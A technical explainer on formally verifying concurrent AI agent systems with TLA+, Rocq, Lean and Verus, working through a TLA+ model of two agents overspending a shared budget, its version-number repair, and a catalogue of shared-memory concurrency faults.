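# Formal verification of AI agent systems with TLA+ and Coq: what can be proved about concurrent language-model services

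## What is being verified, and with which tools

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove what a computer system can and cannot do. An engineer writes a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the system's states and steps, and a program checks claims about it. Some tools work directly on the code instead. A proof covers every run the description allows, unlike tests, which cover only the runs somebody tried. A series of papers from 2026 applies these methods to agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and carry out the actions it chooses.

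An agent system has four parts. The language model is a trained neural network that produces text. The orchestration layer is ordinary code that schedules the agents, stores information they will need later and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. It performs these actions through tools, such as a web search, a command line or a payment service. Shared memory is any store that several agents read and write, such as a database, a tree of files, a vector index (which retrieves text by similarity of meaning) or the list of available tools. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) reprints a very short configuration from production, which specifies the language model qwen3-max, a cap of 20 steps, two remote tools, a local tool that ends the run, and a 20-entry memory in the data store Redis. Most of the proofs concern the orchestration code and the memory, and treat the language model as a component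 that may output anything.

### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

In the week of 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to Redis. OpenAI cached user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request.

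The server reached Redis through a pool of connections that all users' requests shared. Each connection worked as two queues. The server pushed a request onto one queue, took the reply from the other, and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection. The next request to borrow that connection, often on behalf of a different user, then collected the leftover reply. Usually the data had the wrong type and the server reported an error, but sometimes the type matched and the user saw somebody else's data.

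At 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, OpenAI introduced a change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over a nine-hour window, the bug may have exposed payment-related information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data was actually seen was extremely low. It patched the library and added a redundant check that cached data matches the user requesting it.

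Sending a request, cancelling it and reusing a connection are each harmless on their own. The leak occurred only when all three happened in one particular order, and it did not involve the language model.

Agent software had a similar fault three years later, in the TypeScript toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. GitHub's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) describes servers that reused one connection object for several clients. The standard client numbers its messages from zero, so two clients produce the same numbers. The second client's request overwrites the first client's entry in the server's table, and a reply goes to the wrong client. Setups with a single client were safe, so a developer testing with one client would not have seen the fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity as high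 and classifies the fault as a race condition, an error that depends on timing.

### Faults that no single agent commits

Agents are unusually prone to timing errors because they are slow. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) splits each agent operation into three phases: reading from shared memory, generating text, which takes seconds to minutes, and writing the result back or calling a tool. Theories of database consistency assume that a transaction locks the data it reads, or keeps a fixed snapshot of it, for a bounded time. An agent typically does neither while its language model is running. Some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email or making a payment, also cannot be undone.

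Khan constructs an example in which one agent reads a travel date of 14 June and starts drafting a flight reservation. While it drafts, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the 14th. The booking is wrong even though the first agent acted on the information it had, the second recorded the change correctly, and no software crashed.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's account of an experiment at Anthropic early in 2026, describes sixteen agents working on one codebase. When the task became compiling the Linux kernel, each agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. The agents already claimed tasks by writing lock files, but the kernel was in effect one giant task, so the locks did not divide the work.

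Locks are the usual remedy for races. A process must hold the lock before it touches the shared item, and only one process can hold it at a time. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, coordinated through a shared file with a lock. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some updated the file without taking the lock. A proof that assumes every agent takes the lock first is of little use if the language model decides whether to take it, so the orchestration layer has to enforce the rule.

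### The basic terms

Two agents that spend from a shared budget of 100 dollars are enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

A *state* is the value of everything relevant at one moment. For example, the budget holds 100 dollars, agent A has read that figure, and agent B has not started. A single state describes all the machines in a distributed system, which some engineers find unnatural. Leslie Lamport, who created TLA+, writes on a Microsoft Research page that over 40 years of experience showed this approach to be the most generally useful.

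A *behaviour* is a sequence of states that represents one possible history of the system. In one behaviour, A reads 100 dollars, B reads 100 dollars, A spends 60, and B spends 60. An *interleaving* is one possible order in which the steps of concurrent processes take effect. If A had read and spent before B read, B would have found 40 dollars and stopped, so whether these two programs overspend depends on the interleaving.

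The number of possible interleavings grows very quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with three steps each can interleave in 6!/(3!·3!) = 20 ways, and five such agents in 15!/(3!)⁵, or about 168 million. A test suite samples a few of these, usually the same few, because timing on a developer's machine varies little.

A *specification* precisely describes the behaviours that a system may have. For instance, the budget starts at 100 dollars, and an agent may spend only an amount that its last reading covered. The two agents above follow this specification but together spend 120 dollars, so a system can meet its specification and still violate the property that the specification's author wanted.

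The desired properties come in two kinds. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, for example that the agents never spend more than 100 dollars in total. A finite run can refute such a claim, as the four steps above refute this one. The ChatGPT leak broke another safety property, that no user ever receives another user's data. A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, for example that every agent asking for money eventually receives an answer. No finite run can refute this, because the answer might still come after the run ends.

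### TLA+ and its tools

Lamport's *My TLA+ Home Page* describes TLA+ as a high-level language for modelling programs and systems, especially concurrent and distributed ones. The TLA+ Foundation now looks after the language, which resembles mathematics more than a programming language. A specification describes a system's design at a level above the code, using one formula for the starting state and another for the allowed steps.

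The other family consists of proof assistants, such as Rocq and Lean, in which people or AI systems write proofs and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Verus, which verifies Rust programs, differs somewhat because it works on executable code and finds much of the proof automatically.

| Tool | Takes in | Returns | Meaning of a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLC, the model checker for TLA+ | A specification, the properties to check, and fixed sizes such as three agents | No error, or a run that breaks a property | The properties hold in the formal model at those sizes |
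| TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+ | A specification, a theorem and a written proof | The proof steps that pass and those that fail | The theorem holds for every size it covers |
| Rocq and Lean | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Acceptance, or an error in the proof | The theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions |
| Verus | Rust code, conditions on its inputs and results, and proof hints | "Verified", or a condition it could not establish | The code meets the conditions for all permitted inputs, if the assumptions in the file are true |

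According to Lamport's *A High-Level View of TLA+*, TLC is the tool engineers use most. This model checker explores every reachable state of a finite formal model. When it finds a state that breaks an invariant (a statement that should be true in every reachable state), it returns a trace of the steps that led there. *AgentRFC* (2026), which examines protocols for connecting agents, checks 11 invariants one at a time because TLC stops at the first violation. It then replays each resulting trace against a live implementation to see whether the fault is real.

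A check that finds no errors is harder to interpret than one that finds a counterexample. *Token Coherence* (2026) checks a scheme for keeping agents' copies of a document up to date, with three agents and about 2,400 states. Its author believes the result would hold for ten agents but doesn't claim it, because the number of states grows combinatorially and nobody has run the check. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) limits its runs to 12 operations and treats TLC as a way to find counterexamples within that bound. This seems the right way to read TLC results in general. A counterexample shows that the formal model violates the property, but a pass doesn't show that the property holds at larger sizes. Small checks are still well worth running because many concurrency bugs need only two or three participants.

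Passing all of TLC's checks verifies only the design. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Ehsan and Li (2026) had an agent draft coordination protocols for 48 tasks and repair them using TLC's counterexamples until every protocol passed. They then turned the protocols into prompts for the agents that did the work and added a monitor to reject some forbidden steps. In a comparison that included deliberately injected faults, the combined rate of deadlock, where agents wait for one another forever, and livelock, where they keep acting without progress, fell from 31.1% to 14.1%. This was a large improvement, but verifying the protocols did not eliminate these failures.

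TLAPS removes the limit on size but requires a written proof. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) shows how an AI agent can use the tools together to write one. The agent first tests a conjectured invariant with TLC or with Apalache, another model checker, which uses a solver for logical formulas to answer bounded questions. Both give quick feedback and can expose a false conjecture before the agent tries to prove it. Only TLAPS establishes the final theorem. The undated project page of the TLA+ Proof System recommends it for safety properties, but warns that the release then current did no temporal reasoning, which liveness proofs require. Later releases may differ.

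### Rocq, Lean and Verus

Rocq is the proof assistant that was called Coq until 2025. Rocq Prover's *All Releases* says version 9 completed the renaming, and its *Releases* dates version 9.0.0 to 12 March 2025. The old name still appears in package names and in new papers, including Liu's. OCaml's *coq-core Documentation* lists typical uses, including CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and the Feit–Thompson theorem, an algebra result with a long proof. Lean is the proof assistant most similar to Rocq. In both, a user states definitions and theorems in one formal language, and a theorem counts as proved only after the kernel has checked its proof.

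When the kernel accepts a proof, that is very strong evidence that the theorem follows from the definitions, but no evidence that the definitions describe a real system. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026), whose formal core is in Lean, makes this distinction explicit. Lean confirms that the conclusions follow within the encoded logic, and the paper lists the further assumptions needed to apply them to a deployed agent. The kernel, the definitions and those assumptions make up the trusted base, the parts that the proof does not check but that must be correct for it to establish its claim about the real system.

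Proofs vary a good deal in how much of a system they cover, and the word "verified" in a title does not show how much. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting agents' long-term memory from tampering, checks its single-user interpreter in Lean but relies on paper proofs for its protocol for sharing trust among many users. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorising agents' actions, some Lean proofs concern functions in the deployed tool and others concern companion models. One of its main results excludes overlapping pending operations, which are where races occur. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) goes further in one respect, because its theorems apply to the interpreter that calls the language model and therefore hold for every agent written in its language.

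Verus checks the program itself, so there is no separate design that might drift away from the code. As *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains, the programmer adds conditions that must hold before and after each function, along with hints such as loop invariants. Verus translates the code and these annotations into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automatic solver. The weak point is the `assume` statement, which makes Verus accept a claim without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements can hide weak specifications in code that Verus reports as verified, so a reader of a Verus result should look for them first. Khan reports none across 274 proof obligations, but says the result still depends on two axioms and on the real lock behaving as the proof models it.

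Khan also shows that the families combine well. He defines the concurrency faults in TLA+, uses TLC to produce an example of each, and uses Verus to prove that Rust code detects exactly those faults.

### What researchers use for agents

Recent machine-checked work on language-model agents uses TLA+ and Lean more than Rocq. In a rough count of 2026 papers, not a survey of the field, five use TLA+, five use Lean, two use Rocq and one, Khan's, uses Verus. The Lean paper not yet described is *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), which runs each proposed action in a sandbox and lets it proceed only if its observed effects comply with a policy.

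*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) presents the larger of the two Rocq developments, with about 12,000 lines and 454 theorems. McCann works at Mashin, the company whose agent runtime the proofs describe. The main theorem is that a program run through the governed interpreter performs no outside action before a permission check. McCann writes that such a proof guarantees that "it works every time, for every program, forever", which is true of the Rocq definitions but not necessarily of the running system. When McCann compared the two on random inputs, the 188th input exposed a bug that unit tests had missed.

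Liu's development is much smaller, at 1,519 lines and 42 theorems. It treats an agent configuration as a small program and proves, among other results, that an agent with a cap of *n* steps stops after at most *n* rounds, provided that each call to the language model or a tool returns. This also limits cost, so 20 rounds at one cent per call cost at most 20 cents. However, the calculus models running two agents in parallel as pairing their results, which leaves out the interleavings that cause races.

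Rocq itself has no such restriction. *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) is about ordinary processes that exchange messages and involves no language models. It proves that processes following a suitable protocol never deadlock, and that a process waiting to send or receive eventually does so.

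## Describing agents that share a memory as a TLA+ state machine

A TLA+ model of two agents sharing a budget of 100 dollars takes fewer than thirty lines. *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024), a blog post, lists what newcomers learn to write down before they run the model checker: the variables, their starting values, the actions that change them, and the invariants. The module below contains all four, plus a formula called `Spec` that combines the starting values and the actions into one statement about behaviours.

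Each agent repeats three steps. It reads the remaining budget from memory. Its language model picks a cost between 0 and the amount read. The agent then pays that cost and writes back the amount it read minus the cost.

```
----------------------- MODULE Budget -----------------------
EXTENDS Naturals
CONSTANTS Agents, Limit
VARIABLES memory, spent, phase, seen, cost
vars == <<memory, spent, phase, seen, cost>>

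Init == /\ memory = Limit
        /\ spent = 0
        /\ phase = [a \in Agents |-> "read"]
        /\ seen  = [a \in Agents |-> 0]
        /\ cost  = [a \in Agents |-> 0]

Read(a) == /\ phase[a] = "read"
           /\ seen'  = [seen EXCEPT ![a] = memory]
           /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "generate"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<memory, spent, cost>>

Generate(a) == /\ phase[a] = "generate"
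               /\ \E c \in 0..seen[a] : cost' = [cost EXCEPT ![a] = c]
               /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "commit"]
               /\ UNCHANGED <<memory, spent, seen>>

Commit(a) == /\ phase[a] = "commit"
             /\ memory' = seen[a] - cost[a]
             /\ spent'  = spent + cost[a]
             /\ phase'  = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "read"]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<seen, cost>>

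Next == \E a \in Agents : Read(a) \/ Generate(a) \/ Commit(a)

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

WithinBudget == spent <= Limit
=============================================================
```

### Reading the module

`EXTENDS Naturals` imports the arithmetic operators. TLA+ does not build them in because someone might want to use `+` for adding matrices (Lamport, *Specifying Systems*, 2002). `CONSTANTS` declares two parameters, the set of agents and the size of the budget, without assigning their values.

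Four of the five variables correspond to something in the software. `memory` is the shared record of what remains. For each agent, `phase` holds the step it will take next, `seen` the amount it last read, and `cost` the amount its language model last picked. The fifth variable, `spent`, which the real system doesn't need to store, tracks the true total so that we can compare the memory with it. `vars` is shorthand for all five.

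The symbol `==` introduces a definition. `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\in` means "in the set", and `\E` means "there exists". `Init` is a condition on one state. It is true when the memory holds the full budget, nobody has spent anything, and every agent is about to read. `[a \in Agents |-> "read"]` is a function, used here as a table with the entry "read" for every agent.

`Read`, `Generate` and `Commit` are actions, which are formulas relating the state before a step to the state after it. A prime marks a variable's value after the step. So `memory' = seen[a] - cost[a]` is an equation that a pair of states either satisfies or does not, rather than an assignment as in a program. The first line of each action has no primes and gives the condition under which the step is possible. `[seen EXCEPT ![a] = memory]` is the table `seen` with agent `a`'s entry replaced by `memory`. `UNCHANGED`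 lists the variables that keep their values. It cannot be left out, because a formula that did not mention `spent` would allow `spent` to take any value in the next state.

`Next` holds when some agent takes one of its three steps. Since each step belongs to one agent, running the agents concurrently amounts to interleaving their steps.

The hard decision is what to count as one step. `Commit` changes the memory and pays the money in one step, but no real payment service does both at the same instant. Lamport makes a similar simplification in a hardware example: a data line and a "ready" line change together, although real voltages do not. He warns that every omitted detail is a possible source of error. An engineer could build a faulty device from a correct specification because the specification does not require the data to settle before the "ready" line changes.

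### "There exists a cost"

The module represents the language model only as `\E c \in 0..seen[a]`, with no prompt, neural network or probability. A `Generate` step is possible if some cost `c` in that range makes the formula true, so an agent that has read the value 100 has 101 possible next states, one for each cost.

"There exists" can sound like a weak claim, as if one harmless cost were enough. In fact it makes the check stricter. An invariant must survive every step that the formula allows, and by ordinary logic

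```
((\E c : Step(c)) => Safe)   is the same as   (\A c : (Step(c) => Safe))
```

where `\A` means "for all", `=>` means "implies", and `Safe` is a condition on the next state that does not mention `c`. A "there exists" in the description of the system therefore becomes a "for all" in the result. If the invariant holds, it holds for a careful language model, a confused one and one that an attacker has manipulated through a web page. Khan uses the same device: the commit action in his TLA+ leaves the written values free, so his results do not assume that a language model gives the same answer twice.

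The range `0..seen[a]` is an assumption, though. Real output is text, and the range stands for orchestration code that extracts a number from that text and rejects anything above the amount read. Without that code, an accurate formula would be something like `\E c \in 0..1000`, and a single agent could exceed the budget in three steps by reading 100, picking 101 and committing.

Because the formula treats all costs alike, TLC may also report a failure that depends on behavior no actual language model would produce. These false alarms seem acceptable when the property concerns money. Others come from mistakes in the formal model, and *AgentRFC* has a separate label, "MODEL-FAIL", for counterexamples that rest on an assumption its authors introduced without support.

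### Always `Next` or no change

`[Next]_vars` abbreviates `Next \/ (vars' = vars)`, which means that either some agent takes a step or all five variables stay the same. TLA+ users call a step that changes nothing a stuttering step. The box `[]` means "always", so a behaviour satisfies `Spec` if its first state satisfies `Init` and each of its steps is a `Next` step or a stuttering step.

`Spec` allows stuttering steps because other parts of the system can change while its variables stay the same. Lamport's example is a clock that shows only the hour. If the clock is part of a weather station, the temperature display changes many times before the hour does. A formula that required every step to advance the hour would be false of that weather station, even though its clock works perfectly. Similarly, other agents edit files and send messages without changing the shared budget. Stuttering also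 makes it possible to compare descriptions at different levels of detail. A commit that takes five network messages can still satisfy `Spec` if four of them leave these variables unchanged.

TLA+ treats every behaviour as infinite, so a stopped system is one that stutters forever. The module needs no extra lines for an agent that crashes or waits on a language model that never responds, because that agent takes no more steps. But `Spec` also allows both agents to do nothing from the start, so it does not guarantee that any work gets done.

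### Six steps to an overspent budget

TLC needs values for the constants and the name of the property. A short configuration file supplies them:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANTS Agents = {A, B}
          Limit = 100
INVARIANT WithinBudget
```

The invariant fails. One of the shortest counterexamples has seven states, joined by six steps:

| State | Step that led to it | `memory` | `spent` | A has read / picked | B has read / picked |
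|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 100 | 0 | – / – | – / – |
| 2 | A reads | 100 | 0 | 100 / – | – / – |
| 3 | B reads | 100 | 0 | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| 4 | A's language model picks 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 / 60 | 100 / – |
| 5 | B's language model picks 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 50 |
| 6 | A commits | 40 | 60 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 50 |
| 7 | B commits | 50 | 110 | 100 / 60 | 100 / 50 |

B's commit replaces the 40 that A wrote with 50, which B computed from an outdated reading. The agents have spent 110 dollars, but the memory still shows 50 available, which either of them may spend.

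No shorter run can fail, because a single commit spends at most 100, so overspending takes two commits, each preceded by a read and a choice. Of the 10,201 pairs of costs that two agents could pick after both reading 100, 5,050 add up to more than 100, so TLC may well print a pair other than 60 and 50. Only two of the 20 possible interleavings are safe for every choice of costs, and in both of them one agent finishes before the other reads.

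Database engineers call this fault a lost update. Khan reproduced one in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

The variable `spent` is needed to find this error. TLA+ has no types, so users usually first check that each variable stays within its intended range, here `memory \in 0..Limit`. The broken design passes that check in every reachable state, because an agent never writes back less than 0 or more than it read. A monitor that checked only the shared record would report no error while the agents spent without limit.

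### Repairing it with a version number

The standard repair gives the memory a version number, which goes up by one at each successful commit. An agent notes the version when it reads. Its commit succeeds only if the version is still the same; otherwise the agent starts again. The module gains two variables, `version` and `seenVer`, both starting at 0, and two of the actions change:

```
Read(a) == /\ phase[a] = "read"
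           /\ seen'    = [seen EXCEPT ![a] = memory]
           /\ seenVer' = [seenVer EXCEPT ![a] = version]
           /\ phase'   = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "generate"]
           /\ UNCHANGED <<memory, version, spent, cost>>

Commit(a) == /\ phase[a] = "commit"
             /\ IF seenVer[a] = version
                THEN /\ memory'  = seen[a] - cost[a]
                     /\ spent'   = spent + cost[a]
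                     /\ version' = version + 1
                ELSE UNCHANGED <<memory, version, spent>>
             /\ phase' = [phase EXCEPT ![a] = "read"]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<seen, seenVer, cost>>
```

`Generate` stays the same except that its `UNCHANGED` list, like `vars`, now includes the two new variables.

The first five states of the run above are unchanged. A's commit then leaves 40 in memory and raises the version to 1. B had recorded version 0, so its commit changes only B's own phase. B reads again and finds 40, so its language model can now pick at most 40. The work of choosing 50 is lost, and B's commit could fail this way every time.

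The repair works only if `Commit` is a single step. If an engineer splits it into a check of the version followed by a write, both agents can read, choose and pass the check before either writes. They then overspend again, in eight steps instead of six. The data store must therefore support "write if the version is still 0" as one indivisible operation.

The software can safely commit first and pay afterwards, because a crash in between leaves the money reserved but unspent. If it pays first, the commit may be refused after the money has been spent.

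For a single number, comparing amounts would work as well as comparing versions. If the stored amount still equals the amount the agent read, subtracting the cost from either gives the same result. Versions become useful when an agent bases its decision on something that can change and then change back, such as a document that two people edit in turn.

### How TLC searches

TLC explores the states breadth first, moving outward from the starting state. The original budget module has one starting state, and two states lie one step away, since either A or B may read first. Another 203 lie two steps away: one in which both agents have read, 101 in which A has read and picked a cost, and 101 in which B has. TLC can reach the state in which both have read by two routes, but stores it only once.

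*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how the model checker TLC searches a specification's states. TLC keeps a queue of states whose successors it has not yet computed and a set of all the states it has found so far. It takes a state from the front of the queue and computes every possible next state, splitting each "or" into separate cases and each "there exists" into one case per value. If a next state is new, TLC checks the invariant there and adds the state to both the queue and the set. If the invariant fails, TLC stops and follows stored pointers back to the start to rebuild the trace.

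The search checks all states at one distance from the initial states before it moves further out, so the first violation it finds is one of the nearest. TLC guarantees a shortest trace only when it runs on a single thread, because with several threads, one may run slightly ahead of another.

To save space, the set stores a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. Two different states could have the same fingerprint, and TLC would then skip one of them. Lamport estimates the chance of this as *m*(*n* − *m*)/2⁶⁴, where *n* is the number of states TLC generated and *m* is the number of distinct states among them. For a billion generated states, 300 million of them distinct, the chance is about 1%. It is negligible for small checks, and TLC prints an estimate at the end of each run.

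A search like this finishes only if the number of reachable states is finite. Specifications of real systems usually allow any number of processes and queues of any length, so the user has to choose a finite case to check. The configuration file fixes the constants, but the repaired budget still has infinitely many reachable states because a language model may pick a cost of 0. The commit then succeeds and raises the version by one while the memory stays at 100. An agent can repeat this forever, and each new version number makes a new state, so the search never ends.

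The usual way to make the state space finite is to add a constraint, such as `version <= 4`, which the user names in the configuration file. TLC still checks the invariant in a state with version 5 but explores no further from it, so it would miss a fault that needed six successful commits. Requiring every cost to be at least 1 would also make the state space finite, because no more than 100 commits could then succeed. But it would exclude agents that decide to spend nothing, and TLC would report a deadlock once the money ran out, because no valid cost would remain.

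The broken module also has infinitely many states, because `spent` can grow without limit. TLC still terminates because it stops when it finds the violation, six steps from the start.

### How quickly the states multiply

A finite state machine can still have many states. *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a leader election, in which several computers vote on which of them will coordinate the rest. The formal model has 38 reachable states with three computers and more than a million with nine, which is over 26,000 times as many to check.

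In the budget example, two agents that have each read 100 and picked a cost can be in 101² = 10,201 states. Three agents can be in about a million, and five in about 10.5 billion. Khan's largest completed check covered 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds, or about 246,000 a second. At that speed, TLC would need about 12 hours to check the states for five agents and about 14 years for seven. Speeds vary widely between specifications, so these times are rough, but a faster computer would make it practical to check perhaps one more agent.

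Smaller constants help much more. Overspending can still occur with a limit of 1 dollar instead of 100, because both agents can read 1 and both can spend it. With a limit of 3, the 10.5 billion combinations for five agents shrink to 4⁵ = 1,024.

Because the agents in this module are interchangeable, the user can also declare them symmetric to reduce the number of states TLC explores. A state in which A picked 60 and B picked 50 behaves like the one in which A picked 50 and B picked 60, so TLC explores only one of them. That alone would reduce the five-agent combinations from 10.5 billion to about 97 million. Lamport cautions that TLC may check liveness properties incorrectly when symmetry is declared.

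A reply on the TLA+ mailing list, *Where is the code for the state space traversal algorithm in TLC?*, recommends sets of three elements, or five at most, and advises against recording the order of operations. The budget module follows this advice by keeping a running total instead of a list of payments. Khan could not, because the faults he defines are patterns in a history of operations, so his formal model has to log every operation. The check that finished in 38 seconds had two agents, one memory cell and three operations. With three agents and six operations, TLC passed 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

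Counterexamples found at these small sizes also apply to larger systems. The seven-state run above is also a run of a system with ten agents, eight of which never start. Khan makes the same argument for each fault he describes.

Some faults appear only in long runs. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes using TLC on a cluster of ten machines to check DynamoDB, Amazon's replicated database. TLC found a design fault that could lose data, and the shortest trace that showed it had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had all missed it. If the smallest useful case is too big to check exhaustively, TLC can generate random runs instead, though Lamport doubts that this catches many subtle errors.

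### What "no error" means

For the repaired budget with two agents, TLC ends with the message "Model checking completed. No error has been found." Leaving aside the small chance of a fingerprint collision, `spent` never exceeds the limit in any state reachable within the bounds. For those sizes, this amounts to a proof that covers every interleaving and every cost the language models might pick. Extending the result to any number of agents and commits requires an inductive invariant.

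A formal model can also pass a safety check because it does nothing. Suppose the repaired module mistakenly contained `seenVer[a] = version + 1`. Every commit would fail, the agents would retry forever without spending anything, and `WithinBudget` would hold. Mészáros and colleagues include such a case in their tutorial, where a typo stops the election and the safety check still passes.

Lamport recommends giving TLC properties that ought to fail. In the budget module, for example, TLC should refute `spent = 0` within three steps. If it reports no error, something in the module is wrong. TLC can also print how often it used each part of each action, and a count of zero indicates a step that never happens.

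The invariant may be the wrong one, as `memory \in 0..Limit` was. This risk grows when a language model writes the specification. Mészáros and colleagues report that in September 2026 the engineer Boris Cherny used Anthropic's language model Opus 5.5 to describe parts of the Claude Agent SDK in TLA+ and Lean. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. That language is not TLA+, and newer models may do better, but somebody who understands the system should still read the invariant, which is one line long in this example, before trusting the result.

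An invariant concerns one state at a time, so some properties cannot be written as invariants. *graphing tla* gives the example of four threads that each add 1 to a counter without locking it. TLC can find a run in which the counter does not end at 4, but it cannot directly show that the final value depends on timing, because that requires comparing two runs with different results.

This check also doesn't cover speed or expense. Amazon's engineers use TLA+ to find logical faults, but they know of no feasible way to use it to predict how a slow server triggers retries, which add load and slow the server further. The repaired budget could have a similar problem, because each refused commit makes an agent call its language model again. That call is slow and costly, but TLC counts it as one step.

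## Stale reads and other faults of shared memory

The two agents overspent because one acted on a figure that the other had already changed. Database theory rules out such results with a standard called serializability. A concurrent run is *serializable* if its outcome matches that of some run in which the participants work one after another. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) applies this standard to agents. There must be an order in which the agents, running one at a time, would read the same values and produce the same final state as they did in the concurrent run.

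The overspent budget fails the test. If A goes first and spends 60 dollars, B reads 40 and cannot pick 50. If B goes first and spends 50, A reads 50 and cannot pick 60.

With many agents there are too many orders to try, so database theory uses a graph instead. An arrow runs from one agent to another whenever the first has to come earlier in the order. This happens if the second read something the first wrote, if both wrote the same item and the second wrote last, or if the first read an item before the second overwrote it. A run whose arrows form no loop is serializable. In the budget run, A and B each read the memory before the other overwrote it, so each has to come before the other, and the arrows form a loop. A loop doesn't always mean a wrong result. If both agents had spent nothing, the arrows would have formed the same loop, but the result would still have been correct.

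Serializability does not require an agent to act on current information. When Khan's travel agent booked a flight for the wrong date, the execution was still serializable, because its outcome matches a run in which the agent books first and the user moves the trip afterwards. Someone paying for the flight would want a stricter rule that requires everything the agent read to still be true when it acts.

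### Locks and optimistic control

Two classical methods make runs serializable. Under two-phase locking, a process takes a shared lock before it reads an item and an exclusive lock before it writes one, and it keeps all its locks until it finishes. Several processes can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock prevents any other process from locking it. Under optimistic concurrency control, a process takes no locks and keeps its writes private until it finishes. The system then checks whether another process has overwritten anything it read. If so, the process discards its work and starts again. The version number in the repaired budget is a simple case of optimistic control.

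Both methods assume short transactions, but agents' transactions are long. *Position* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) points out that an agent holding a lock while its language model runs blocks all the others, and that an agent that fails the final check may waste minutes of computation.

Agents also read a great deal, often searching whole code repositories and listing everything in a cluster before changing one item. The more an agent reads, the more locks it needs and the more likely it is that someone has since changed something it read. Many of those changes are harmless, such as a new line in a log file, but neither method distinguishes them from harmful ones.

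The last difficulty is that many of an agent's actions take effect immediately. Optimistic concurrency control needs to keep unfinished writes private, and locking needs a way to roll back a process when two are waiting for each other, but an agent can't hold back or undo an email it has sent.

Databases also offer weaker guarantees with less overhead. One, *read committed*, only prevents a process from seeing another's unfinished writes. Yang and colleagues suggest that this may be enough for agents that debate one another and mostly edit their own arguments, while agents editing a shared codebase may need full serializability.

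### Khan's catalogue of faults

Khan defines each fault as a condition on a history `h`, a log with one record per operation. The record lists what the agent read and wrote, the values, and the times, where the time is simply the length of the log so far. In TLA+ notation, `#` means "is not equal to" and `~` means "not". Between two sets, `\cap` gives the elements they share, and `\` gives the elements of the first that are missing from the second. The four main conditions are:

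```
StaleGeneration(h) ==
  \E i, j \in 1..Len(h) :
    /\ h[i].agent # h[j].agent
    /\ \E c \in h[i].read_set \cap h[j].write_set :
         /\ h[i].read_time  < h[j].write_time
         /\ h[j].write_time < h[i].write_time
         /\ h[i].read_values[c] # h[j].write_values[c]

PhantomTool(h) ==
  \E i \in 1..Len(h) :
    /\ h[i].planned_tool \in (h[i].read_registry \ h[i].write_registry)
    /\ h[i].planned_tool # NULL

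CausalCascade(h) ==
  \E j, p \in 1..Len(h) :
    /\ ~h[j].aborted
    /\ p \in h[j].preds
    /\ h[p].aborted

ToolEffectReordering(h) ==
  \E i \in 1..Len(h) :
    /\ Len(h[i].io) >= 2
    /\ h[i].co # h[i].io
    /\ IsPermutation(h[i].co, h[i].io)
```

The two registries list the tools available when the agent read and when it committed. `preds` contains every operation whose results this one relied on, directly or indirectly. `io` is the order in which the agent issued its writes, and `co` is the order in which they took effect.

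| Fault | Short trace |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | Agent 2 reads an empty cell at time 0. Agent 1 writes `v1` to the cell at time 1. Agent 2 commits at time 2, still relying on the empty cell. |
| Phantom tool | An agent sees tools `t1` and `t2` and plans to call `t1`. Somebody removes `t1`. The agent commits the call anyway. |
| Causal cascade | Operation *p* writes `v1`. Operation *j* reads `v1` and commits. The runtime aborts *p* but leaves *j* in place. |
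| Tool-effect reordering | An agent writes to `c1` and then to `c2`. The write to `c2` takes effect first. |
| Split view | The main copy of a cell holds 10, but a second copy has not caught up and is still empty. Two readers get different values. |

The overspent budget is a case of stale generation. B read 100 at time 0, A wrote 40 at time 1, and B committed at time 2.

A split view can occur only when a store keeps several copies of its data. Khan's main formal model has one copy, so he treats this fault separately. He proves that two reads from the main copy at the same version always return the same value, so a system can avoid split views by reading only from the main copy.

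Causal cascades are hard to recognise in ordinary logs, which often don't record aborts or dependencies. For such logs Khan uses the broader condition that an operation read a value no surviving write produced. Every cascade with a surviving reader meets this condition, but so does a harmless read of a value loaded before logging began.

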